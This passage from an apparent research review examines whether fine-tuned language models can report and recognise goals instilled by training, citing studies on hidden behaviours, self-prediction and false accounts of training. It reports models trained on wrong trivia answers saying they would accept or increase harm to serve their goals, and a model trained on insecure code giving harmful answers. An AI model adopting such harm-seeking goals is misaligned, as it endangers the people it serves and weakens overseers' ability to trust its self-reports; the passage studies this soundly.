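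The add-on had learned to report one behaviour per model, so it may have been poorly suited to describing a goal behind dozens of behaviours. Or the model may have learned many separate habits and had no single goal to report. The add-on's reports may also not be the model's own, because the add-on changes the model and may be detecting its habits rather than letting the model report them.

### Does the model know where the goal came from?

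A model that says "I like risk" claims a preference without saying where it came from. Bozoukov and colleagues sometimes told the model that they had fine-tuned it to choose in a particular way and asked which way. A correct answer shows that the model can identify its preference, but the researchers had already told it that the preference came from training.

Agarwal's experiment shows how misleading such a question can be. When he falsely told an untrained model that it had been trained to avoid five ingredients, it named at least one of them as something it avoided in 65% of its answers. Models that had been trained to avoid them named at least one in only 19% of theirs.

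Trained preferences don't seem harder for models to report than ones they already had. Before any training in self-report, GPT-4o's reported weights matched the weights it used about as closely for characters it had learned about in fine-tuning (0.54) as for characters it had to imagine (0.46). The comparison is rough, because common sense could help it with the imagined characters.

Shenoy and colleagues have some evidence that their add-on detects new behaviours more readily than old ones. It reported two hidden behaviours in 22 to 26% of answers when they were added to the model after the add-on was trained, but in only 8 to 10% when they had been there from the start. This doesn't show that a model can tell when it acquired its own preferences, because the add-on had learned what was normal for the original model.

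In these studies, nobody asked a model whether a trained goal was foreign to it, and the results provide little evidence about whether models endorse such goals. Vaugrante and colleagues come closest, because models they had trained on wrong answers to trivia questions said they would prefer to accept or increase harm if it served their goals. But retraining reversed that preference, and nobody told the models where the preference had come from or asked whether they wanted to keep it. An experimenter could do both, using false accounts of training as well as true ones. If a model rejected every preference that it was told came from training, including those it had all along, it would be responding to the account and not to anything it knew about the preference.

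Patients who feel estranged from themselves under deep brain stimulation are better placed than models to judge whether a goal is their own, because they remember how they used to behave. Weckauff and colleagues' model, which was trained on insecure code, also treated its harmful answers as unlike itself, but it didn't recognise that it would give them.

Engineers could supply the missing memory by showing a model its answers from before and after fine-tuning. The model might then say that it had changed, but anyone else who read the record could say the same. Blandfort and Pawar gave models a history of their own behaviour and had them predict what they would do next. Another model given the same history made more accurate predictions (*r* = 0.28) than the models made about themselves (*r* = 0.19).
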